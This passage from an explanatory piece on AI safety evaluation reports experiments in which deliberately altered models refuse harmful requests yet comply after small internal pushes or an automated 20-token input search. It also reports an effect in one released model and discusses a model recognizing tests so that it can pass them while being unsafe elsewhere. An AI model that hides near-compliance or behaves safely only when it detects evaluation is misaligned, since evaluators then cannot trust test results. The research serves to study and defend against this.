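| Answered after a push in the harmful direction | 0% | 96% | 8% | 83% | 17% | 88% |
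| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Random disturbances as large as the optimized attack led to harmful answers on at most 12 percent of prompts.

The probe correctly indicated that the altered models were refusing. An evaluator would go wrong only by inferring from those refusals that the models were far from complying. Tests that interfere with a model's hidden layers also measure something different from behavioral evaluations. People who use a model through a company's website can't add vectors to those layers, so a model could fail these tests and still be safe on every input it receives. Such interference is a realistic threat for a model whose weights anyone can download.

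One of the experiments did involve ordinary inputs. Jiang and colleagues ran an automated search for 20 tokens that, when added to a harmful request, would make the Llama models comply. The search succeeded for 52 percent of 25 requests on the altered model and 16 percent on the original. This stronger search over inputs therefore found a behavioral difference between the models that the fixed prompts had missed.

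Jiang and colleagues built these models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. They also examined five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four with safety alignment and one without it as a control. Of the four aligned models, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a statistically clear effect. It complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push in the harmful direction, compared with 8 after a random push. Four models are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but Jiang and colleagues found no gap close to those in the constructed models.

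Internal evidence might be most useful for making behavioral tests more informative. Santos-Grueiro points out that two models with identical outputs in every test may still differ in their internal activity. An internal signal for "this is a test" would not by itself count against a model, since an always-safe model may recognize tests too. An evaluator would have to weaken the signal and see whether the model's behavior changed. Suppose this reduced the share of tests the model recognizes from 99.99 to 90 percent. A model that is unsafe in every unrecognized test would then have practically no chance of passing 1,000 independent tests, compared with a 90 percent chance before. The evaluator would still have to assume that the model has no other way of recognizing tests, and that weakening the signal didn't change its behavior for some other reason.
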